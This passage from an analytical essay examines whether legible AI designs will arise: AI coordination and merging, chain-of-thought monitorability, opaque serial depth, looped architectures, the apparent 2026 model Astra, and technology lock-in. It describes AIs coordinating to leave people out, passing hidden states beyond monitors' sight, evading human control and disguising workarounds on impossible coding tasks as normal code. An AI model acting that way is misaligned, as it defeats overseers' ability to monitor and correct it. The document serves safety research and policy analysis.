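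This is the strongest evidence against early pressure from AIs themselves. If agents can cooperate on this scale while their goals are opaque, they have less reason to prefer partners whose goals they can read. But these agents had little reason to betray one another. They came from the same developer, were in the same evaluation and seem to have wanted much the same information, which an agent could share without losing it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each agent gains by cheating. The incident shows that agents can work together when their interests match, but leaves open whether they would keep an agreement that one of them would gain by breaking.

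These numbers, again invented, illustrate the difference. Suppose an agent gains 2 from helping a reliable partner, for example by sharing information, and loses 1 if the partner is unreliable. If p is the chance that the partner is reliable, helping is worthwhile when 2p is greater than 1 − p, so p only has to be above one third. With a merger, the agent might gain 10 if the partner is reliable but lose 200 if it isn't, so p has to be above about 95%. Knowing that the partner came from the same developer might raise p from 50% to 90%, which is more than enough for sharing information but not enough for a merger.

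But the incident gives developers more reason to want to know what agents are trying to do, because they can no longer assume that agents will act separately just because someone intended them to. OpenAI's shutdown, pauses and tighter restrictions that summer were sensible responses to an emergency, but they limited what opaque models could do without making the models' goals any more legible.

### Whether common origin is enough

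Two copies of the same AI might not need to inspect each other. Salib suggests that an AI could predict to some degree what an exact copy of itself would do. If it is inclined to keep an agreement, it has reason to think the copy will too. This takes almost no effort, works even if neither can read its own weights, and avoids the difficulty of making code understandable to another AI.

But copies can have conflicting interests. An AI that wants to bend as much metal as possible itself will want the same metal as its copy. Salib thinks such self-centred goals are likely to be the default, because training has to reward an AI mainly for what it does and not for what happens elsewhere. A commenter on Dai's post noted that AIs have a much stronger reason to cooperate if they care about the total number of paperclips and not about who makes them. An AI would have to know which kind of goal its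 copy had, and therefore which kind it had itself.

Owners' instructions create differences too. All the agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games ran on Kimi-K2, but their different instructions led some to try to deceive their opponents and others to avoid deception. An agent that trusted every other Kimi-K2 agent would have been easy to exploit. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on groups of fairly similar AIs, likewise expects cooperation to emerge from each member's incentives rather than from training on a single objective. Shared origin is therefore most useful inside one company, where the agents have the same owner as well as the same developer. Without that shared origin, a legible design might have first been adopted there.

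Agents from rival developers have less in common. They may have learned from much of the same text by similar methods, but *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that people are even more alike in how they develop and still have trouble coordinating. A rival developer could also train its agents to imitate the signs of a trustworthy agent. If agents trust each other because of their common origin, agents from different developers would need another basis for trust.

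Agents from different developers might meet often. Suppose three developers supply 50%, 30% and 20% of all agents, and the agents meet at random. The chance that two of them come from the same developer is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so 62% of meetings are between agents from different developers. A market with one dominant supplier would have fewer such meetings and less pressure toward legibility.

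Even so, the agents could begin with something easier than reading goals. A developer could certify that an agent runs an unmodified version of its model, and perhaps that the agent's instructions contain nothing hostile. Other agents would then rely on the developer's reputation, as customers do. This would help with routine trade, but it would reveal nothing about goals the developer had missed. A government or company also might not accept a rival's certificate when much more was at stake.

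Agents from different developers might also cooperate because they share an interest. One commenter on Dai's post noted that European powers divided up Africa more or less peacefully while remaining rivals elsewhere, and expected AIs with different designs and owners to find similar ways of leaving people out. The powers had enough shared interest in the spoils to cooperate without a common origin or full knowledge of one another's intentions. AIs that could cooperate on the same basis would not have to become legible first.

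A comment on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes a more hopeful possibility. AIs that care about power and have unrelated goals are in conflict with one another, while AIs that share even some human values have a natural basis for an alliance. The other AIs might then ally against them. But an AI with no interest in human values could gain by pretending to have them and joining the first alliance, so that alliance's members would have a strong reason to check whether newcomers really share those values. If several developers built AIs like these while people were still in charge, the developers would have the same reason to check, and could require legible goals before letting their systems work together.

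## Readable and hidden reasoning in current models

Developers already choose how much of an AI's reasoning people can read. Readable reasoning differs from readable goals, but either may require a developer to give up speed or capability so that people can see what the system is doing. Current choices therefore partly test whether pressure toward legible AI can constrain developers while humans are still in control. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model that puts less of its reasoning into text and reportedly uses a cheaper architecture that hides more of it.

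### Why models write out their reasoning

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, data passes once through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. This limits how many steps the model can do in sequence before it outputs a token. If a problem needs more steps, the model must write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). On hard enough tasks, the text serves as the model's working memory, so people who read it can see at least part of the reasoning.

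If each step of a 300-step calculation needs the result of the one before, a model that can do 20 steps per token has to write at least 14 intermediate results before it can give the answer. It wouldn't have to write any if it could do all 300 steps in one token.

This explains why models write, but not why people can understand what they write. Models first learn by predicting text that humans wrote, which works best if words mean roughly the same to the model as they do to people. Later training rewards chains of thought that lead to good answers, whether or not people can read them, but so far they have mostly stayed readable.

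Developers therefore got readable reasoning as a by-product of the best way they had found to make models more capable. Because they didn't have to give anything up for it, the readable models of 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of any pressure toward legibility. Cases where a developer could get the same capability at lower cost by hiding more of the reasoning are more informative.

A recurrent network feeds its hidden output back into itself, so it can keep working without writing. In a looped transformer, a block of layers processes the same token several times before the model writes the next one. Other designs carry hidden numbers from one step to the next instead of written tokens, as the fictional OpenBrain's model does in *AI 2027*. COCONUT, a research model from Meta, does this by feeding its entire hidden state back into its first layer. A design like this has no fixed limit on how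 long it can reason before it writes anything.

### Counting the unwritten steps

In 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure the difference between readable and hidden reasoning, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of computation in a model that doesn't pass through anything people can interpret. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since specified that text counts as interpretable only if the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand. The model must not add tokens with no human meaning, and developers must not train it to use ordinary words as a code for its hidden states.

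For a standard transformer with L layers, a hidden width of d (the number of values it carries for each token) and a context of S tokens, Redwood Research gives the approximate depth as

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the long sums that each layer computes. A computer can add numbers in pairs, and all the pairs at the same time, so adding 1,024 numbers takes only ten rounds.

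A small transformer with 10 layers, a width of 1,024 and a context of 4,096 tokens has a depth of 690, because each layer contributes 40 + 12 + 17 = 69 steps.

| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with 1,000 tokens of written reasoning | 10 × 69 | 690 |
| Four of the ten layers run four times each | (6 + 16) × 69 | 1,518 |
| All ten layers run four times each | 40 × 69 | 2,760 |
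| 1,000 steps of reasoning passed on as hidden numbers | 1,000 × 690 | 690,000 |

Written reasoning does not increase a model's depth, however long it is, because each written token interrupts the chain of hidden computation. Looping makes a model a few times deeper, and reasoning entirely in hidden numbers multiplies its depth by the number of steps. Redwood Research found no open-source reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. If this tiny model reasoned for 1,000 hidden steps, it would be about 40 times deeper than any of them.

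Ordinary scaling increases depth slowly. In open-source models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, and therefore roughly with the eighth root of training compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow about 22% a year (5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22) and double in about three and a half years. A developer can double depth in a single generation by running every layer twice.

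Opaque serial depth measures what an architecture allows, so it stays the same even if training turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish. Redwood Research accepted this limitation so that developers could calculate depth before training a model, when the design is still easy to change. The measure can also overstate how much room a model has for dangerous hidden reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 steps of depth come from a simple normalisation procedure that has no learned parameters and could not contain any such reasoning. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in its definition.

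### What readability costs

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) presented 13 evaluations of how well a monitor, usually another AI, can work out what a model did and why. In some, researchers add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint affected the answer. In others, the monitor identifies the steps behind a solution or says whether a model cheated on a coding task. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. They also did better when models reasoned for longer.

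To find out how much extra computing power readable reasoning requires, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. A small model that reasoned for longer could often match a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. In a hypothetical example, a large model uses 10 units of computing power per token and solves a problem in 500 tokens, while a small one uses 2 units per token and needs 4,000 tokens. The small model uses 8,000 units, 60% more than the large one's 5,000, but produces eight times as much text for a monitor to read.

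The developer could also have used that extra computing power to let the large model reason for longer. By choosing the small model, it gives up a little capability for much better monitoring, a loss that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once and tested capability on maths, science and coding, so the loss could be larger on less familiar tasks. It also didn't count the time users spend waiting for an answer.

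OpenAI wrote that it might become necessary to accept this tax as models improved and people used them for more important work. This suggests that the pressure for readable reasoning was real but not yet strong enough to determine which models OpenAI sold.

Making a model's internals readable takes much more computing power. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small transformers in which they forced most of the weights to zero, so that each artificial neuron connects to only a few others. This let them trace how the model did some simple tasks. For example, they found the few parts that record whether Python code opened a string with a single or double quotation mark and then close it with the same kind. But these models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary transformers of equal ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping larger ones interpretable.

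In the earlier example of AIs that lose output to disputes, legible AIs could be about 10.5% less capable and still break even. Computing power and capability are measured in different units, but a hundredfold increase in computing power is far outside that margin. Even if tracing took less computing power, learning how a model closes a quotation falls far short of learning what it is trying to achieve.

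### What is known about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer report on the model's testing, calls the decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability substantial.

Most of the decrease comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly so, which leaves out evidence the monitor needs. The difference is especially large at the medium reasoning setting, and on several tests it mostly disappears when Astra and Sol write the same amount. Wording also explains some of the decrease. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described similar workarounds as normal modular code. Astra's actions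 and final answers were more revealing than Sol's, but a monitor with access to everything still generally did worse with Astra.

Astra also needs to write out less of its reasoning. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, it could do many more tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer and so left no room to reason elsewhere. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can do this way may have increased about tenfold. Redwood Research had estimated that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, could do tasks that take a person about three minutes without writing any reasoning, and that this length was doubling about once a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take more than three years. The two estimates may use different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but even a fivefold increase would be well ahead of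 the trend.

OpenAI has published much less about Astra's architecture than about its behaviour. In early September, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, or looping. In a follow-up for Fortune, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, Kahn (2026) wrote that the design applied to part of the model. Kahn also reported that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, criticised The Information for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning readable.

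This nearly confirms that Astra is a looped transformer, because saying that the company limited a technique implies that the company used it. But it is a journalist's paraphrase, and Pachocki promised to share details of the architecture later. He was more precise about depth in a post quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, where he wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

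GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a doubling in depth since then would be roughly in line with ordinary scaling. However, Redwood Research thinks it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor, an increase that would take three and a half to five and a half years at the usual rate of growth. Pachocki's statement rules out a model that reasons for thousands of hidden steps, but not a sudden increase of this size.

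OpenAI and Redwood Research also disagree about whether the architecture made Astra harder to monitor. Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes are not specifically responsible for Astra's greater ability to control what its chain of thought looks like. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, and thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. OpenAI knows far more about the model, but its statement in the system card is about this control and doesn't directly explain why Astra writes a shorter chain of thought. Either greater depth or greater skill would reduce how much a model needs to write.

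The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka says that looping adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would, but doesn't by itself suppress the visible chain of thought. The model may then need fewer written steps, as a larger model of the ordinary kind may too. If he is right, developers could lose readable reasoning without choosing an opaque architecture, just by making ordinary models larger.

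### Whether other developers will hide more reasoning

Looping is attractive mainly because it saves computing power. Kahn reports that in some studies looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less of it. At that rate, a developer that refused to use them would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance, at a time when business customers are complaining about their AI bills. The savings may not hold for frontier models, since the largest published looped model in mid-2026 had only 20 billion parameters.

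Hidden reasoning also appeals to developers because a chain of thought that leaves out part of the reasoning is less useful for rivals to copy. Rivals can train a cheaper model on a better model's outputs, which works especially well if they can copy its reasoning steps. American companies and the US government have accused Chinese developers of training models this way.

Several of the safety experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Once a leading company has used looping in a flagship model, others may copy it and go further. Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Pachocki that others might do so even if OpenAI doesn't. Making a standard transformer deeper requires training a new one, but a developer may be able to deepen a looped model just by running the block more times. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained a model that usually ran about 32 loops,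 and found they could run 64 when they used it.

There are also technical reasons to doubt that reasoning will become mostly hidden. Loop counts in published research have fallen as models have grown. Geiping and colleagues' model had 3.5 billion parameters, while Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses only two loops. Some looped models become unstable or stop improving after a handful of loops. Designs that pass hidden numbers from token to token are also slow to train. An ordinary transformer can learn from every position in a document at once because the text is already there, but a model that depends on its own earlier hidden states has to compute them in order. Many researchers are looking for ways around this and may find them.

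Developers also have their own reasons to keep reasoning readable. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what happened in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all use of Astra that involves tools. Much of what it spent on that monitoring would be wasted if the chains of thought became useless. A company that can't tell why its agents misbehaved will also find it harder to sell them.

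Public expectations add to this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if The Information's report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. But OpenAI released Astra about two days after the report, and nobody had written the red line down precisely enough to tell whether the company had crossed it.

The choice OpenAI describes, to limit the number of loops, is therefore mixed evidence about the pressure. If more loops would have made the model more efficient, OpenAI gave up some efficiency to keep the reasoning readable, and the pressure changed how it built the model. But more loops might not have helped much, in which case OpenAI gave up little by limiting them. Only OpenAI knows which is true. Either way, it released a less readable model than its predecessor because it judged the new model's behaviour to be better and was willing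 to rely on that judgement.

### Disclosure and commitments

Outsiders could judge these choices better if developers reported them. A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to publish the range of opaque serial depths across their most capable models and have an independent organisation verify the figures. The verifier could interview employees and give them a way to report false figures, without having to see the architecture. Companies could state depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, which would reveal little about how their own models work.

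The proposal covers any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Including prototypes matters for timing because a company can abandon an architecture fairly cheaply at that stage. By the time the public hears about a finished product, the company has already spent the money and built its plans around the architecture. Whether it could still go back affects how long opaque designs last.

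Redwood Research also wants companies to give outside experts access to their evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let them run their own experiments. Finally, it wants each company to publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability. The policy would have to state in advance which architectures the company considers risky and what evidence would persuade it that one of them was safe. If OpenAI then described its use of looping as limited, readers could compare that use with a limit the company had already set.

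OpenAI has made a weaker commitment. It will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour extends to new situations. It has not stated the limit, although it plans to share more about its approach. It also expects that if future generations lose as much monitorability as Astra did, it will soon be much less confident that its current monitoring can detect many forms of misbehaviour. Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, which he said would require careful technical specifications as well as political will.

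A standard would help most if companies want readable reasoning but fear losing customers to rivals that give it up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers each earn $10 billion if both limit looping and $9 billion if neither does, because customers trust the models less. If only one limits it, that developer earns $7 billion and the other $12 billion. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Published depth figures would let each developer check that the other was keeping an agreement. The developers would then use legibility to cooperate much as AIs are supposed to, except that they would inspect each other's architectures rather than goals.

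Readable text may not be the only way to monitor a model. OpenAI is also investigating methods that look for signs of misbehaviour in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. DiffusionGemma is a model that refines text and hidden numbers together, and Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers can often work out what its hidden states represent. Redwood Research considers this kind of work worthwhile but doubts that it can fully replace written reasoning, and expects it to become less effective as models grow. If Redwood is wrong, developers could adopt hidden reasoning and lose less of their ability to monitor models, so they would have less reason to limit it.

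### Who gets to read the reasoning

Even if a model wrote out all its reasoning, its goals would not be verifiable. One of OpenAI's tests on health questions added a patient's opinion and measured whether the model's answers changed. Astra's answers did change overall, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the opinion, even when the chain was long. Its final answers did mention the opinion more often than Sol's. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed a fairly simple influence on a single answer, and a goal that affects everything a model does could be harder to notice.

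The pressure in these cases also comes from a different source than market pressure for legible agents would. OpenAI wants to read Astra's reasoning in order to supervise it. Other AI models do most of the reading, but OpenAI runs them and its staff receive their reports. Nobody has shown that an AI agent gets better terms from other companies' agents because its reasoning is readable, and this would be difficult under present arrangements because developers have commercial reasons to keep the full text from outsiders.

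OpenAI brought in Apollo Research to test Astra for deception. Apollo had three days with the model and could see its chain of thought for two of them. It compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol. If even an invited evaluator gets only limited access, a competitor's purchasing agent will presumably get none. Developers could therefore keep reasoning readable for years without giving AIs any new basis for trusting one another.

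Hidden reasoning could give AIs a private way to communicate. Redwood Research warns that once developers have deeply recurrent models, it may be very easy to let them exchange hidden states instead of writing messages. Groups of agents could then share far more than people could follow, and opaque serial depth would not fully capture the change. But the receiving model would see only the states that the sender passed on, so it would still need a way to check that the sender acted on those states and had no other goals.

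## Whether opaque designs would last

Nobody can read the goals of any leading AI system in autumn 2026, so legible designs would have to displace opaque ones that are already in use. Better technologies often displace older ones, but economists have described conditions under which a design that gets ahead early stays ahead, even if most users would have done better with another.

### How an early lead can become permanent

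An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on which option people adopted first, not only on which is better. The economist Brian Arthur worked out the best-known model of this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In the model, two designs compete for adopters who arrive one at a time. Each adopter picks whichever design is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half naturally prefer one design and half prefer the other. Both designs become more valuable with use, because makers learn and improve later versions. An observer knows all of this but not the order in which the adopters will arrive.

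Suppose the two designs are a legible AI and an opaque one. Cautious adopters get a + rL from the legible design and b + rO from the opaque one. Here L and O are the numbers of earlier adoptions of each, r is the value that each earlier adoption adds, and a is greater than b. Cautious adopters switch to the opaque design when

O − L > (a − b) / r.

If some adopters prefer the legible design by 10 units and each earlier adoption of a design adds 2 units to its value, they switch once the opaque design leads by more than 5 adoptions, because a lead of 6 is worth 12 units. Both they and the adopters who care more about performance then choose the opaque design, so its lead grows and nobody chooses the legible one again. Similarly, if the performance-focused adopters prefer the opaque design by 10 units, they switch once the legible design leads by more than 5.

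Until one design leads by 6, each new adopter is equally likely to choose either. From an even start, each design has a 50% chance of taking the whole market, and one reaches the deciding lead after 36 adoptions on average. If the opaque design starts with a lead of 4, the legible one's chance falls to one in six. If performance-minded adopters preferred the opaque design more strongly, by 20 units, they would keep choosing it until the legible one led by more than 10. The legible design's chance from an even start would then be 6/17, or about 35%.

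A sponsor who wanted the legible design to win would spend far less by paying early. From an even start, even if the first six adopters were all performance-minded, it could persuade them with 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and almost nothing, or about 30 units for a lead of 6. If the sponsor waits until the opaque design leads by 50, a cautious adopter needs 2 × 50 − 10 = 90 units to choose the legible design, and a performance-minded one needs 110. The sponsor would have to pay the next 45 adopters about 2,500 units in all just to reopen the contest, with the opaque design still 5 ahead. Arthur concluded that small subsidies would not bring back a technology that the market had excluded, but large ones could drive out the dominant one.

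Both designs can survive if the gains from use run out soon enough. If each design stopped improving after four adoptions, use would add at most 8 units to either, so cautious adopters would always choose the legible one. Shared improvements also help both survive. If each adoption added 2 units to the chosen design and 1 unit to its rival, cautious adopters would choose the legible design until the opaque one led by more than 10 adoptions, twice the lead it needed before. A legible AI that used the same chips and training data as opaque ones would therefore be harder to shut out than one that needed its own.

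Arthur thought most real cases were simpler than his model. In these cases, people adopt a technology for good reasons, and by the time conditions change, users and their equipment have adapted to it. One of his examples is FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s. Opaque AI could follow the same course. Developers chose large neural networks because they worked, at a time when no AI agent had to convince another of its goals. If such assurance becomes valuable, developers will already have built an industry around systems that can't give it.

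### How often markets get stuck

Other economists doubt that early leads often leave people with a worse technology. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, agree that past choices affect later ones in any economy with durable goods. Often this does no harm. In other cases people regret a choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it. Liebowitz and Margolis see a market failure only if people passed up a better path that was available and that someone knew about or could have discovered.

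Liebowitz and Margolis think people are unlikely to stay on a worse path when someone knows of a better one, because that person can usually profit by leading others onto it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from design A and only 4 from design B, so everyone chooses A, even though B would be better if enough people used it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that somebody may own each design. With 100 expected adopters, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting early ones, and B's owner up to 2,090. B's owner can therefore outbid A's and recover the money from later adopters.

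Their main historical case is the contest between Betamax and VHS, two formats for home video recorders. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. Within months, VHS was outselling Betamax there. Arthur had cited VHS as a possible case of an inferior format winning by luck, but on their account VHS won despite its late start because it offered what buyers wanted.

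Legible AI would have a harder time repeating this. Anyone can tell whether a tape is long enough for a football game, but buyers can't easily distinguish an AI with readable goals from one whose goals only seem readable. An owner who subsidizes a technology early also recovers the money only through what buyers later pay. Companies might pay for legibility that helps their agents win better contracts, but they would pay much less for a lower chance that people lose control of AI, because most of that benefit goes to people outside the sale. Subsidies could therefore spread legibility as a commercial feature without providing the legibility needed to protect against disaster.

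Liebowitz and Margolis's distinction between avoidable and unavoidable mistakes also matters less here. If developers reasonably believe in 2026 that opaque systems are good enough, choosing them might be a blameless error, but that would not help people who later could not replace those systems.

Much of the evidence against harmful lock-in comes from private markets. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry by Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), reported that claims of inferior outcomes in those markets lacked empirical support, but added that less is known outside markets. Governments played a large part in one of the best-documented cases of lock-in. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) studied why most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, cooled with ordinary water, although experts considered other technologies better. He attributed this largely to the US Navy, which adopted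 light water early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the time a civilian market existed, the design had a long head start, and it was entrenched before its rivals were ready.

In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, which attributes the choice of light water mainly to non-technical factors. One type of light-water reactor now dominates new construction. But calling light water inferior means comparing a mature design with less developed rivals, so it is hard to know how much anyone lost by choosing it.

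The Navy chose a reactor design for submarines, and that choice settled much of the design of power station reactors before anyone had to supply electricity to a city. The two uses have different requirements. Developers selected today's AI designs for their ability to learn from text and complete tasks, and those designs may likewise become standard for agents that sign long contracts or control infrastructure because they were ready first. The comparison is weaker when it comes to replacement, because a reactor runs for decades and a leading AI model may be out of date within months.

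### What holds opaque AI in place

Computing also has path dependence. Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. This can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. Neural networks made little headway on early computers, then took off once researchers ran them on graphics chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) places the turning point at AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

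Chipmakers have since adapted their chips to the winning approaches. A blog post from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, describes modern AI chips as exceptionally good at matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the work in a neural network. Hooker warns that specialized chips make it increasingly costly to pursue ideas outside mainstream research. *Beyond Moore's Law* applies this warning to generative AI, where chips optimized for transformers could lead developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps.

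How much this hurts legible AI depends on what form legible designs take. A neural network with a readable component for its goals might run well on today's chips. A program built from explicit goals and logical rules probably wouldn't, because it would spend much of its time on operations that those chips do slowly. The small sparse networks whose workings OpenAI's researchers could trace are an intermediate case. They need extra computing power, perhaps partly because today's chips gain little from skipping zeros. If so, different hardware would reduce that need but probably not eliminate it.

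Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, including chips for sparse networks. The algorithms would be ready when the chips arrived and would give manufacturers a reason to build them. But a manufacturer will want many likely customers before it commits to a new chip, and developers who can't yet show that their legible design is competitive will have trouble finding those customers.

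Software, training data and skills matter as well. Engineers have spent years writing programs that split a transformer's training across thousands of chips, and they have learned to recognise when a training run is about to fail. Developers have collected enormous amounts of text for models that learn by predicting it. A design that needed examples labelled with the goals behind each action would start with far less data. These resources reinforce one another, since engineers learn to use the software that everyone has, and manufacturers design chips to run it.

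Even safety work can help an opaque design last. When a developer builds better monitors for transformers, or finds a reliable way to limit what they can access, the existing models become safer to use. The developer then gains less by switching to a more legible design, and its monitors may not work on the new one. Monitoring is still worthwhile because it protects people from systems already in use.

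### What could loosen it

New models replace old ones quickly. If the best model typically kept its lead for seven weeks, the lead would change roughly seven times a year, and each change would give some developer a chance to build its next model differently.

But a new model can use an old architecture. Nearly all the leading models are still transformers, a design from 2017, and the looping that OpenAI reportedly uses in Astra modifies that design. Adopters in Arthur's model choose permanently, while AI developers choose again with every generation, so their spending on the last model needn't commit them to its architecture. But the advantages an architecture has accumulated in chips, software, data and skills remain when a model is replaced.

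Automated research could wear down those advantages. AI agents might rewrite the software for a neglected design, test thousands of variants and work out how to train it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid technological development once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, for example a century of progress in a decade. They expect this even if computing power stops growing in the near term. If a legible design needed three years of research to catch up with opaque ones, a tenfold increase in speed would reduce that to less than four months.

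But faster research doesn't necessarily make switching safer for one competitor. While a developer spends four months catching up, a rival that keeps improving its opaque model also gets three years' worth of research done, so the developer falls as far behind as it would have in three years at the slower pace. It could avoid this if the rival agreed to wait, or if public funding paid for the legible design while companies carried on as usual. Arthur suggested something similar for neglected technologies in general, with a central authority paying for people to adopt and explore the promising ones.

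Automated researchers may also favour existing designs. They learn from published papers and code, most of which deal with the dominant designs, and their employers will judge them by the next model's performance. They can also write software much faster than anyone can build a chip factory. A legible design that runs on existing chips could therefore displace opaque ones within months of becoming competitive, whereas one that needs new hardware might take years. If AI systems become decisive a year or two after they take over design work, as the fast forecasts suggest, only a legible design that runs on existing chips would displace opaque ones before then.

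### Architecture, goals and power

Replacing an opaque architecture would not necessarily remove the goals opaque systems had pursued, or return power to people who had lost it. Lock-in occurs when an earlier choice persists because reversing it is too difficult or no longer possible. Architectures, goals and power can each be locked in while the other two change.

| What is locked in | What stays the same | What can still change |
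|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How the most capable systems work | Their goals, through retraining, and who controls them |
| Goals | What the most capable systems try to achieve | How they work, if each successor inherits the goals |
| Power | Who decides which systems exist | Whatever those in power choose to change |

Chips and software tie developers to an architecture, but a developer can still retrain a transformer to behave differently. Goals persist instead because an AI that can design its successors will usually want them to share its goals. In the racing version of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 radically changes its architecture by turning much of its neural network into readable code, but people still lose everything because the new system keeps much the same aims.

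In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different goals perfectly, far into the future. They argue that it would also be feasible to build AI-based institutions that would, with high probability, pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim that this would be possible, not that anyone would do it. Their claim also doesn't depend on such an institution keeping one architecture, and it would have little reason to do so if it found a better one.

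Legibility could make this form of lock-in stronger. To preserve a goal perfectly, an AI has to know what the goal is and check that each successor has it. An opaque AI can't do either reliably, so its goals may drift as it builds new versions of itself. Once it learned to build legible successors, it could stop the drift. If pressure toward legibility came after human control ended, it might lock in whatever goals the AIs in power had at that moment, including goals that people gave them by mistake.

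Who holds power affects whether an AI system's architecture and goals last. As long as people decide which systems run, they can in principle replace an architecture or retrain a model that has the wrong goals, even if that is extremely expensive. If AI systems hold that power, only they can make such changes, and they would have little reason to change their own goals.

Locked-in opacity could also harm the AIs. They might realize that both sides would gain from disclosing their goals but have no credible way to do so. Their opacity, which they hadn't chosen, would add to the obstacles that Clifton expects early in AI development.

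Sensible precautions could keep AI designs opaque. Suppose two companies use AI agents to run their ports, and each agent works out that it could cut its costs by 5% if the other could read its goals. Each company has forbidden its agent to change its own code, because an agent that rewrites itself is hard to supervise. The agents can recommend legible replacements, but the companies would have to pay for them, retrain staff and put up with months of disruption. If the companies decline, their control keeps the designs opaque even though both agents would rather be legible. The companies could still change their minds later. If the agents escaped human control first, they could make the change themselves, and the companies would have no say in the replacements' goals.

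### Building a legible successor from opaque parents

AIs that can't read each other might be able to avoid the problem by building a joint successor. When Dai proposed merging in 2008, he thought checking a joint successor during its construction would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI was running. If he was right, early opacity might not matter much in the long run, because two opaque AIs could still build a legible successor to replace them.

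Two AIs can verify a successor they build together more easily than they can verify each other. An existing AI can show its partner a false copy of its code, or hide a program that restores its old goals. With a new AI, both parents can watch every part go in, on a computer that both have inspected. They can also do their own checking, whereas Dai's alternative, self-modification, needs a trusted third party to check it. Dai thought that this alternative might stop short of producing a single agent, because once only two groups were left, nobody would remain to act as the third party.

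However, watching a construction only helps if the builders know how the parts produce a goal. If both parents know only how to train neural networks, they could agree on the data, record every change to the weights and still be unable to tell what goal the finished network had, just as human developers can't today. Joint construction prevents tampering by one parent, but it doesn't rule out a goal that neither parent intended. To rule that out, the parents would need a legible design that somebody had already invented. Dai's argument therefore removes the need to read old systems, but somebody must still be able to read the new ones.

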